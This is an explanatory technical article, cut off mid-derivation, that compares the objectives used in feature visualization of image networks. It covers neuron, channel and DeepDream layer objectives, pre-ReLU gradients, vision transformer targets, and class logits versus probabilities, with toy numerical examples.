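# Optimization objectives in feature visualization: neurons, channels, directions and combinations

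## What is feature visualization, and what does an objective do in it?

Feature visualization is a way of studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks part of a trained network, such as one internal detector or one output class, and has a computer build an image that activates that part strongly. The image is evidence about what the part responds to. The computer usually builds it by optimization, starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels slightly to increase the chosen response. Many papers call this procedure activation maximization.

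Feature visualization has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) starts from this experiment and borrows its term for such an image, the preferred stimulus. One way to look for preferred stimuli in a network is to run a large photo collection through it and keep the photos with the strongest responses. But if a detector responds to a photo of a bird on a branch, the photo alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch matters. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives this as the main reason to optimize an image instead, because optimization helps separate what causes a response from what merely tends to appear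 alongside the cause.

The objective is the single number that the optimizer raises, computed from the network's activity. The same network and starting noise can produce quite different pictures depending on whether the objective is the activation of one detector at one position, the activation of that detector at every position, or the network's score for "candle".

### Layers, channels and activations

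A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer slides each filter across its input and takes a weighted sum at every position. Most of these networks then apply the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The input to ReLU is called the pre-ReLU value, and the output is called the activation.

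*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy layer with inputs (0.2, 0.4, 0.6). The first unit has weights (0.34, −0.02, 1.01), so its weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The third unit has weights (−3.33, −4.50, −0.92), so its weighted sum is −3.018, which ReLU sets to 0.

In a convolutional layer each filter produces a whole grid of such numbers, one for each position in the image. Stacking the grids of all the filters gives a three-dimensional block, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures as a cube: two axes for position, $x$ and $y$, and a third axis, $z$, for the filter. Write $a_{x,y,z}$ for one entry. Several terms name different ways of cutting the block:

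- A channel is all the entries with the same $z$, that is, one filter's responses across the whole image.
- A spatial neuron is a single entry: one channel read at one position.
- An activation vector is all the entries at one position, one number for each channel.

A layer's activation space is the set of all its possible activation vectors. It has one axis for each channel, so a layer with 512 channels has a 512-dimensional activation space. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of channels.

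The meaning of "neuron" varies. Olah and colleagues use it for a single entry when they list objectives, but for a whole channel in much of their discussion. Nguyen and colleagues treat "neuron", "unit" and "feature" as synonyms. "Unit" is safer than "neuron" for a channel considered as a detector regardless of position.

### The optimization problem

Let $\mathbf{x}$ (in bold, to keep it apart from the position $x$) be an image and $a(\mathbf{x})$ the activations it produces. Feature visualization looks for

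$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \big[\, J(a(\mathbf{x})) - R(\mathbf{x}) \,\big],$$

where $J$ is the objective and $R$ is a regularizer, a penalty on images that the researcher considers unnatural. The standard method is gradient ascent. At each step the computer works out how $J - R$ would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and moves all the pixels at once in the direction of steepest increase:

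$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = \mathbf{x}_t + \epsilon \left( \frac{\partial J}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t} - \frac{\partial R}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t} \right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size. Feature visualization uses the same kind of calculation as training a network, but it changes the image instead of the weights.

In the toy example, we can treat the three inputs as the image and the first unit's activation as $J$. Because $J$ is a weighted sum, its gradient is the list of weights. With no penalty and $\epsilon = 0.1$, one step moves the input from (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.234, 0.398, 0.701), and the activation rises from 0.666 to about 0.780. Every further step adds the same 0.114, so the activation grows without limit. If we instead add the penalty $R = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2$, whose gradient is $\mathbf{x}$, the first step reaches only (0.214, 0.358, 0.641), with an activation of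 0.713. The input eventually settles at the unit's weights, (0.34, −0.02, 1.01), where the two gradients cancel. Doubling the penalty halves each of these final values.

The third unit is harder to optimize because its pre-ReLU value is so far below zero that a small change to the input leaves the activation at 0. The gradient is therefore zero, so gradient ascent cannot update the input.

In a deep network, the gradient changes at every step and the objective has many local maxima. Gradient ascent finds one of them, which may not be the highest. It also takes many steps. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 for most of their images.

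### Noise, and why a regularizer is always present

Without $R$, optimizing an image for a real network usually produces fine, high-frequency noise that looks like nothing to a person but gets a very strong response. An image has so many pixels that the search can raise $J$ in a vast number of ways, few of which occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture contributes, because pooling and strided convolutions, which shrink the grid from layer to layer, put checkerboard patterns into the gradient, though they say they do not fully understand the effect. They also link the noise to adversarial examples, images with small alterations that make a classifier go wrong. Practical methods therefore all restrain the search, so every finished image reflects both $J$ and $R$. Some methods penalize differences between neighboring pixels. Others shift, rotate and rescale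 the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes score well. A third group allows only images that a separately trained generative model can produce. These images look the most realistic, but Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that nobody can then tell the contribution of the network under study from that of the generative model.

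The way an image is optimized can have a large effect on the result, even when the target stays the same. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports the selectivity of images optimized for the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, in a model that predicts brain activity. Selectivity here is the target region's activation divided by the average across all the other regions. Optimizing at full resolution from the start gave a ratio of 3.59, while starting at 64 pixels and moving up through 128 to 256 gave 13.33.

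No single regularizer suits every target. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared two kinds of target in the same layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion: raw channels, and features extracted by a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to split activations into simpler parts). Without a plausible starting image, the images for both kinds collapsed into noise in every case they tried. Mild smoothing improved the images for raw channels but spoiled those for the extracted features. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, list "regularization artifact" among the standing biases of activation maximization. So a difference between two images is good evidence about their objectives only if the regularizer was the same, and even then the regularizer may have suited one objective better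 than the other.

### InceptionV1

Much of the work on objectives uses InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues designed it for the 2014 ImageNet competition, where it won the classification task, and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It takes a color image of 224 × 224 pixels and returns scores for 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds. It has 22 layers with weights, and ReLU follows every convolution. Most of the network is made up of nine modules, each of which runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks their outputs into one block. Interpretability researchers call these blocks mixed3a to mixed5b and treat each as a layer. The sizes below come from Szegedy and colleagues, and the descriptions from *Feature Visualization — Appendix*, which shows an image for every channel.

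| Layer | Positions | Channels | What the channel images tend to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | Simple textures, tiled across the image |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | More complex textures, still very local |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | Complex patterns and some parts of objects, such as dog eyes |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | Parts of objects with some context, such as trees against sky |
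| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | Wheels, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | Particular kinds of snout; some units mix unrelated things |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | Particular animal species; mixtures such as satellite dishes and sombreros |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | Specific subjects such as candles, in images that are harder to read |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | Mostly nonsensical collages |

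The nine layers have 5,488 channels in total, few enough for a person to browse, but mixed4a alone has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 spatial neurons.

InceptionV1 makes feature visualization look more effective than it generally is. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used this network because its neurons seem "unusually semantically meaningful", but could not explain why they are. Fel and colleagues found that the 2017 method, which works so well on InceptionV1, fails on larger modern networks, however many random transformations one adds. Researchers still study InceptionV1. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, examined mixed4a to mixed4e with newer tools.

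### From one objective to a menu

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximization. Their networks were small by later standards, with three hidden layers, and had learned either from handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels or from 12 × 12 patches of natural images. The objective was the value of one hidden unit before its nonlinearity. In place of a penalty they fixed the overall size of the image,

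$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert = \rho} h_{ij}(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $h_{ij}$ is unit $i$ of layer $j$, and they rescaled the image to the average size of the training examples after each step. For a first-layer unit the answer is proportional to the unit's own weights, as in the toy example. For deeper units they tried nine random starting points and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each finished pattern back in and checked how all the units responded; mostly, the pattern was specific to the unit it came from. The agreement between starting points broke down on patches of 20 × 20 pixels, and they doubted that larger images would allow one simple picture for each unit.

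Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, credited Erhan and colleagues with the method and applied it to convolutional image classifiers. Much of the later work focused on $R$. For instance, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new regularizers because earlier images had been hard to recognize. In 2017, Olah and colleagues remarked that notable papers on the subject usually had a regularization method as one of their main points.

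Their own article also set out five options for the objective $J$: a spatial neuron, a channel, a whole layer, a class logit (a classifier's raw score for a class) and a class probability, which the softmax function computes from the logits. DeepDream, the 2015 program known for filling photographs with animal faces, uses the layer objective. The article also discussed directions in activation space, strongly negative activations, pairs of units and reconstructing an image from its activations. Such objectives are not limited to convolutional networks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applied the channel objective to a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches, by pooling one hidden dimension over all the patches.

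*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the distribution of activations in each channel matches that of real reference images, rather than maximizing activations. This discourages the repetition common in images made by maximization.

The table gives the 2017 list and its main extensions. $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the layer's grid, $h_{x,y}$ is the activation vector at one position, $s_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and $\mathbf{x}_0$ is a given image. *Native Objectives*, the documentation for the feature visualization library Lucent, defines the channel objective as a mean over all $H \times W$ positions. A caricature, which exaggerates the activations of $\mathbf{x}_0$, uses an objective related to the one in the last row.

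| Objective | Formula for $J$ | Question it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial neuron | $a_{x,y,z}$ | What drives this channel at this position? |
| Channel | $\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,z}$ | What drives this channel across the whole image? |
| Layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{x,y,z} a_{x,y,z}^2$ | What excites the layer as a whole? |
| Class logit | $s_k$ | What counts as evidence for class $k$? |
| Class probability | $e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$ | What makes class $k$ likely compared with the other classes? |
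| Direction | $h_{x,y} \cdot v$ | What drives this weighted combination of channels? |
| Negative activation | $-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,z}$ | What pushes this unit down? |
| Combination | $w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2$ | What drives two targets at once? |
| Feature inversion | $-\lVert a(\mathbf{x}) - a(\mathbf{x}_0) \rVert^2$ | What does the layer keep of a given image? |

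## One position, one channel or a whole layer?

The simplest objectives differ in how much of a layer's block of activations they read. For a layer with $H \times W$ positions and $C$ channels, they are

$$J_{\text{neuron}} = a_{x,y,z}, \qquad J_{\text{channel}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} a_{x,y,z}, \qquad J_{\text{layer}} = \frac{1}{HWC}\sum_{x,y,z} a_{x,y,z}^2 .$$

The last one is the DeepDream objective, written as a mean instead of a sum. Taking the mean divides the objective by a constant, which changes the length of each step and the balance with any regularizer, but not the direction of the objective's gradient.

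Most of the visible differences between the resulting images follow from the gradients:

$$\nabla J_{\text{neuron}} = \nabla a_{x,y,z}, \qquad \nabla J_{\text{channel}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y} \nabla a_{x,y,z}, \qquad \nabla J_{\text{layer}} = \frac{2}{HWC}\sum_{x,y,z} a_{x,y,z}\,\nabla a_{x,y,z} .$$

A spatial neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. A 3 × 3 filter in the first layer covers 3 × 3 pixels, and a 3 × 3 filter on top of that one covers 5 × 5. The gradient is zero outside the receptive field, so optimizing a neuron in an early layer changes only one small patch of the image. In deep layers, the receptive field can cover the whole image.

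The channel gradient is the average of the gradients of its neurons over all positions. Because a filter has the same weights everywhere, a pattern that excites the channel in one place also does so in others, and every extra copy raises the mean. According to Lucent's documentation, optimizing a channel should therefore produce the same feature "over and over again", while optimizing a neuron should produce a single instance.

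In the layer gradient, each entry's gradient is weighted by $2a$, so entries that are already strong dominate the step and entries at zero contribute nothing.

### A six-pixel example

For example, a row of six pixels might be split into three pairs: (0.1, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.3). One filter has weights (−1, 1) and measures how much brighter the right pixel of a pair is than the left. A second filter has weights (1, −1) and measures how much brighter the left pixel is than the right. Before ReLU, the first filter gives 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, and the second gives −0.4, −0.1 and 0.3.

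The table shows the first filter's pre-ReLU values after one gradient step of size 0.3. The neuron and channel objectives use this filter's output before ReLU, while the layer objectives use the output of both filters after ReLU.

| Objective | Left pair | Middle pair | Right pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting image) | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Neuron, middle position | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Channel | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
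| Layer, mean of squares | 0.48 | 0.12 | −0.36 |
| Layer, plain mean | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The neuron objective changes only the middle pair. The channel objective pushes all three pairs equally toward dark-then-bright, and a second step would reverse the right pair, so all three would show the same pattern. The mean of squares increases every contrast by a fifth in its existing direction. The right pair becomes more strongly bright-then-dark because the second filter is active there. The next step adds another fifth, so the growth compounds. With the plain mean, every active entry gains the same amount, so the faint middle contrast grows slightly relative to the strong one on the left.

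The pairs in this example don't overlap. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, each inner pixel would count +1 as the right half of one window and −1 as the left half of the next, and the channel gradient would cancel everywhere except at the two ends. This mostly doesn't happen in deep networks, because ReLU and max pooling make the gradient at each position depend on what is already there. A position where the feature is already slightly stronger can then develop its own copy of the feature.

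### What a channel image or a neuron image can hide

The mean over positions can be the same for one strong response and many weak ones. In mixed4a, which has 196 positions, a value of 19.6 at one position and 0 elsewhere gives the same score as 0.1 everywhere. An image full of repeated wheels could therefore come from a unit that detects a wheel-like texture or one that detects a single wheel, since extra copies raise the score either way. Making the neuron image as well takes little extra compute and helps tell the two apart. If a single position still produces one complete wheel, the unit probably detects the object.

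Repetition is therefore weak evidence about the network. Zhu and Cangelosi saw tiling in the middle and deep channels of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, and suggested that it may help the network handle changes of pose and scale. But the channel objective would produce tiling in any convolutional network. They also found clusters of ladybugs and butterflies in MobileNet's class images, which they attributed to a strong reliance on local features. MobileNet averages its last grid over all positions before it computes the class scores, so extra ladybugs can also raise the ladybug score. However, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2 average in the same way, and Zhu and Cangelosi describe the images from those two networks as more coherent or more sharply segmented, so the networks may really differ.

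A single optimized image can make a unit seem more specific than it is. In *Feature Visualization*, the basic image for unit 143 of mixed4a has eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. They concluded that the unit mostly detects fur texture. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a color and texture close to dog fur.

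Optimizing a single neuron avoids the repetition but produces a pattern at only one position. Away from the border, the choice of position matters little, because moving one position in mixed4a just shifts the optimal pattern by 16 pixels in the image. So although the layer has far more neurons than channels, visualizing all of them would reveal little more than visualizing one per channel.

Position matters more near the border, because convolutional layers usually surround their input with zeros. Suppose there is a zero to the left of the first pixel in the example. The filter (−1, 1) then gives 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 there, a faint edge that exists only because of the padding. Part of a border neuron's receptive field also lies outside the image, where the optimizer can't draw anything. The channel mean includes these border positions. *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016), an example for the Keras library,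 leaves the two outermost rows and columns on every side out of the objective to avoid border artifacts.

### Defaults in Lucid and Lucent

Olah and colleagues recommend the neuron and channel objectives for understanding individual features, and they made most of the images in their 2017 article with the channel objective. Software also makes the channel the easy choice. Lucid, a TensorFlow library, accepts a target as a short string. The first example in its tutorial is "mixed4a_pre_relu:476", which means channel 476 of mixed4a before ReLU. Lucent, the PyTorch counterpart, also turns a layer name and a number into a channel objective.

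Lucent's neuron objective uses the center of the grid by default, which is far from the borders. A 14 × 14 grid has no exact center, so the library uses the lower right of the four middle positions, (7, 7) when counting from zero. A user can also choose a window of positions, which covers more than a single neuron but less than the whole channel. Lucent's documentation lists no layer objective, but a user can write one as a custom function.

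The value of an objective means little without these settings. In the Lucid tutorial, channel 476 reaches about 1,151 with the default random transformations and 2,420 with none. The second score is higher because the image is less constrained. Scores from different channels are therefore comparable only when the transformations are the same, and even then the channels may have different natural ranges.

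The neuron objective suits a researcher who wants to see a single instance of a feature, or who suspects that position matters. Researchers usually choose the channel objective to survey hundreds of units. People use the layer objective to get a first look at the kind of pattern a layer responds to, or to make art.

### Silent units

The "pre_relu" in Lucid's string gives the optimizer a gradient to follow even when a unit is inactive on the starting noise. *Deep Dream with TensorFlow*, a tutorial notebook, gives this as its reason for reading layers before ReLU.

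The third unit in the earlier toy layer was stuck in this way, with a weighted sum of −3.018. But the gradient of its pre-ReLU value is its list of weights, (−3.33, −4.50, −0.92). One step of size 0.1 along this gradient raises the value by about 3.22, to 0.20, which activates the unit.

The six-pixel example has the same problem at one position. If the channel objective used the first filter's output after ReLU, the right pair would never change, because the output there is zero. The optimizer would strengthen the two existing copies of the pattern and never add a third.

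Using the pre-ReLU value also changes the objective slightly. Raising the value at one position from −5 to −1 counts as much as raising it at another from 1 to 5, although the next layer receives zero from the first position both before and after the change.

It also removes only the ReLU at the target, so the gradient still passes back through the ReLUs of all the earlier layers. Lucid has a workaround, which the PyTorch library visual reimplements. For the first 16 steps, whenever the ordinary gradient at a ReLU is zero for the entire image, the library lets the gradient through anyway, except where it would push a negative value lower. After that, it returns to the ordinary rule.

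Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, argue that the difficulty goes beyond a bad start. They built toy objectives whose best input is a completely white image, with pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white). If the objective is the sum of the ReLUs of all pixels, a pixel that starts below zero never moves. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of zeroing them, gets such pixels moving but can create false peaks. For example, with slope 0.1 and a single pixel $u$, take

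$$J = \mathrm{LReLU}(u) + \mathrm{LReLU}(-0.2u).$$

White scores 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 and black scores −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. But from any negative starting value, the gradient leads to black.

Their remedy uses the ordinary ReLU to compute activations and the leaky slope only to compute gradients. They tested it on the class scores of ResNet18, an image classifier, and measured every finished image with the original network. After 500 steps, the average score was about 330 instead of 300, or 130 instead of 100 when they also applied slight blurring and rotation. Using leaky ReLUs for both activations and gradients did worse than using ordinary ones.

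However, the modified gradient can add its own content. At a slope of 0.3, far above the best range, the image for the class "poncho" filled with something like animal faces. Linse and colleagues speculate that a dominant part of the network processes faces.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (2025) also changes only the gradient computation, but does so to reduce the influence of weakly active neurons. With this change, plain gradient ascent on pixels quickly produced readable features in several ImageNet classifiers. Neither method follows the objective's true gradient, so researchers have to run the finished image through the original network to check that it activates the target.

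### DeepDream

The layer objective became famous before the other two were part of an established toolkit. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), posted on Google's research blog on June 18, 2015, described starting from an ordinary photograph, choosing a layer and strengthening whatever that layer had detected. It phrased this as an instruction to the network: "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" A second post, *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), released the code on July 1 and led to what *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* later called "a small art movement". Google's *deepdream* repository has been read-only since December 2023.

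The feedback comes from the factor $a$ in the gradient. If a patch of cloud weakly activates channels that respond to birds, the first step makes the patch slightly more bird-like. Those channels then respond more strongly and carry more weight in the next step, until a detailed bird appears. The weights are updated at every step, whereas a caricature keeps pushing in the direction of the original photograph's activations.

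*Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the notebook that came with the release, implements the objective in one line by setting the gradient at the chosen layer equal to the layer's own activations, which is the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum a^2$. The default layer is the output of the module that interpretability researchers call mixed4c. The notebook shifts the image at random by up to 32 pixels before each step and takes ten steps at each of four image sizes, from small to large.

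The usual advice about ReLU does not apply here, because squaring pre-ReLU values would reward strongly negative values as much as strongly positive ones. The TensorFlow notebook accordingly uses pre-ReLU values for single channels but squares mixed4c after ReLU.

Later versions of DeepDream changed the formula, so two images with that label may come from different objectives. The Keras example combines four layers of InceptionV3, with weights from 1.0 for the earliest to 2.5 for the deepest. TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial maximizes the plain mean of two layers, without squares. As the last row of the six-pixel table shows, a plain mean weights every active entry equally, without the extra weight that squaring gives to strong ones.

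A DeepDream image reflects the photograph and the training data as well as the layer. Mordvintsev and colleagues reported that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. Animals were common because the network was trained mostly on pictures of animals. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers produced whole objects. The researchers claimed only that the method conveys "a qualitative sense of the level of abstraction" a layer has reached, which seems about right. Because the objective adds up hundreds of channels, the image doesn't show which one produced a particular eye or tower. A channel that the photograph doesn't activate may never appear.

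There are several ways to control the result. One is to feed the output back in repeatedly with a slight zoom, until the original photograph has no more effect, which happens soon. The Caffe notebook also lets the user supply a "guide" image, such as a picture of flowers. At each position, it finds the guide's activation vector that has the largest dot product with the image's own, and pushes the image toward that vector instead of its own. A third way is to start from a photograph but use the channel objective, as the TensorFlow notebook does with one channel of a sublayer of mixed4d under the heading "More castles!"

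### Targets in vision transformers

Much recent work studies vision transformers, which have no channels in the convolutional sense. Each image patch becomes a token, a vector that the network updates layer by layer. The common ViT-B model has 197 tokens, one for each patch in a 14 × 14 grid and one for classification, and each token has 768 dimensions. A single dimension at one token resembles a spatial neuron. The average of that dimension over the tokens resembles a channel, and Zhu and Cangelosi defined their targets as such averages.

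Transformers only partly resemble convolutional networks. Attention lets every token draw on every other, so even in an early layer the gradient for one token can reach the whole image. Positions and channels also have a clear meaning in a convolutional network, whereas "feature map" can refer to several things in a transformer. Each transformer block computes several sets of vectors, so a researcher has to say which set the target comes from. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) makes this point about Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image behind a prediction.

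The choice of which activations to optimize affects whether feature visualization works. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that standard methods gave uninterpretable images for keys, queries and values, the relatively small vectors that attention uses to compare and combine tokens. The same methods worked on the larger vectors inside the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Even in fairly deep layers, a feature's activations across the patches formed a map of where the feature was in the image, so a single patch's activation is still meaningful in those layers.

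Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025) used that method in *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* to compare five ViT-B models with different training. The early layers of all five gave similar low-level patterns. In late layers, CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, seemed to respond to recognizable things, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone, to complex abstract shapes. The researchers picked the neurons at random and judged the images by eye, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

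Other studies target dictionary elements and look for real image patches that strongly activate them instead of optimizing an image. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) takes the nine patch tokens that activate each element most and has a vision-language model describe their patches. Its target is one feature at one place, the counterpart of a spatial neuron.

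*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives examples of information that averaging over tokens can lose. People inspected about 6,600 dictionary elements from three models, and those from early layers made sense mainly at the level of single patches. One first-layer element responds to an L-shaped corner that fits inside a patch, but not to the same corner when it crosses a patch boundary. An optimized image of aligned corners would not reveal this. Other elements respond to a particular row, column or patch of the image, using position codes that the network adds to its tokens. Changing the pixels can't alter these codes, so an image optimized for the average over tokens could miss the main thing such an element responds to. The study still averages over tokens when it traces how elements influence one another from layer to layer, because many tokens carry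 similar features and the full calculation would be too large.

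## Class logit or class probability?

A classifier's final layer has one number for each class and no grid of positions, so the distinction between neuron and channel doesn't apply there. A researcher who wants an image for the class "candle" chooses whether to optimize that class's number before or after softmax turns it into a probability.

Write $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for the logits of the $K$ classes. Each logit is a weighted sum with no ReLU after it, so it can take any value, positive or negative. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total:

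$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

For three classes with logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

### What each gradient pushes on

It is easiest to start with the logarithm of the probability:

$$\log p_k = s_k - \log \sum_j e^{s_j} .$$

The last term is the LogSumExp of the logits. A small increase in one logit $s_j$ increases the LogSumExp by $p_j$ times as much. The gradient with respect to the image is therefore

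$$\nabla \log p_k = \nabla s_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla s_j = (1 - p_k)\,\nabla s_k - \sum_{j \neq k} p_j \nabla s_j .$$

The first part pushes the image to raise the target logit, with weight $1 - p_k$. The second part pushes it to lower every other logit, weighting each by its probability. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the weights on the other logits add up to $1 - p_k$, the same as the weight on the target.

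The gradient of the probability itself is

$$\nabla p_k = p_k \nabla \log p_k .$$

The gradient of the probability points in the same direction as the gradient of the log probability, but its length is multiplied by $p_k$. The table gives the weights for the example, with the first class as the target. The last row shows another objective, the target logit minus the highest other logit.

| Objective | Weight on $\nabla s_1$ | Weight on $\nabla s_2$ | Weight on $\nabla s_3$ |
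|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Log probability | 0.335 | −0.245 | −0.090 |
| Probability | 0.223 | −0.163 | −0.060 |
| Logit minus best rival | 1 | −1 | 0 |

For the plain probability, the weight on the target is $p_k(1 - p_k)$, which is at most 0.25 and nearly zero when $p_k$ is near 0 or 1. If a network with 1,000 classes gives them all equal logits on the starting noise, each has a probability of 0.001 and the weight is 0.000999. The weight is the same at a probability of 0.999. Taking the logarithm raises the weight to 0.999 at the low probability but only to 0.001 at the high one, while the logit's weight is always 1.

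A larger step size makes up for a small gradient, as do optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each step by the recent size of the gradient. But the regularizer's gradient doesn't shrink along with the objective's, so a regularizer that is mild when optimizing the logit can overwhelm the objective when optimizing the probability.

### Why early work preferred logits

In 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman maximized the logit with an L2 penalty, $s_k - \lambda \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2$, for a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image at the end. They chose the logit because an image can reach a high class probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, and they wanted the optimization to concentrate on the target class. They also tried maximizing the probability, found that the results were "not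 visually prominent", and took this as confirmation.

Changing an image can raise the target class's probability by lowering the logits of rival classes, without making the image look more like the target. For example, if the logits are (0, 5, 0) and the first class is the target, its probability is 0.007. If the image changes so that the second logit falls from 5 to 0, the target's probability rises to 0.333, although its own logit hasn't changed.

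However, the weak gradient could also explain the faint images. If we treat the target logit as linear near the starting image, with gradient $g$, and ignore changes in the other logits, the logit and the penalty balance at $\mathbf{x} = g / 2\lambda$. If we maximize the probability instead, with a starting value of 0.001 and the same $\lambda$, the objective and the penalty balance at an image about a thousand times fainter. Simonyan and colleagues gave no measurements and didn't say whether they adjusted $\lambda$ for the second experiment.

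Olah and colleagues also found that optimizing logits gave better-looking images. They described logits as the evidence for each class, and probabilities as the likelihood of each class given that evidence. They called the pushing down of rival classes the "standard explanation" for the difference, but suggested that optimizing through softmax may simply be harder. This difficulty had sometimes come up in work on adversarial examples, where the remedy was to optimize the log probability above, in its LogSumExp form. In their experience, this worked no better than optimizing the raw probability.

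This result is evidence against one version of the alternative, which attributes the problem to a weak gradient at the start. The log probability is highest for the same images as the probability, but its gradient on the starting noise is about a thousand times stronger, so the LogSumExp form should have helped if a weak start were the main problem. This makes the explanation based on rivals somewhat more likely. But the log probability also flattens as the probability approaches 1, so the result doesn't rule out trouble late in the optimization. Olah and colleagues also reported the result as an impression, without images or numbers.

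### Evidence that many classes share

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor. The logits (12, 11, 10) give the same probabilities as (2, 1, 0). The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits.

A single logit can include evidence that is common to many classes. Suppose the image gradient of every logit has the form $\nabla s_j = g + d_j$, where $g$ is the same for all classes and $d_j$ is specific to class $j$. The gradient of the logit objective is then $g + d_k$. In the gradient of the log probability, $g$ cancels because the target class contributes it with weight $1 - p_k$ and the other classes with total weight $-(1 - p_k)$. The same happens on a smaller scale among similar classes. If a hundred dog breeds hold nearly all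 the probability, raising all their logits equally barely changes the probability of any one breed.

The next table shows how far the objectives can diverge for the first of three classes.

| Logits | Target logit | Target probability | Target minus best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | 1 |
| (12, 11, 10) | 12 | 0.665 | 1 |
| (12, 13, 10) | 12 | 0.259 | −1 |
| (−8, −20, −20) | −8 | 0.99999 | 12 |

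Zhu and Cangelosi's reason for optimizing logits is that a high probability may only mean that the other logits are low, as in the last row. The third row shows the opposite problem. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that an image optimized for the "hartebeest" logit is likely to also activate "impala" strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. The impala logit can even be higher, and the image may then not show what is unique about the target class. Nguyen and colleagues prefer selective stimuli, which activate one class above all others, and recommend optimizing the probability or its logarithm to find them.

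Whether shared evidence is a flaw depends on what the image is for. Tan fur and thin legs may well be part of what the network uses to recognize a hartebeest, even if they count equally toward "impala". A logit image can show these features, while an image optimized for probability is more likely to emphasize whatever separates the two animals, such as the horns.

Rearranging the formula for the log probability gives

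$$s_k = \log p_k + \log \sum_j e^{s_j} .$$

The logit objective is thus the log probability plus a term that rewards evidence for any class. This may be partly why logit images look more vivid.

### The case for probability

The best argument for probability comes from treating feature visualization as sampling from a distribution of images. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, wanted varied, realistic images of a chosen class. Let $p(\mathbf{x})$ be the probability of an image in the world being modeled, and let $p(k \mid \mathbf{x})$ be the classifier's probability $p_k$ for that image. Bayes' rule gives

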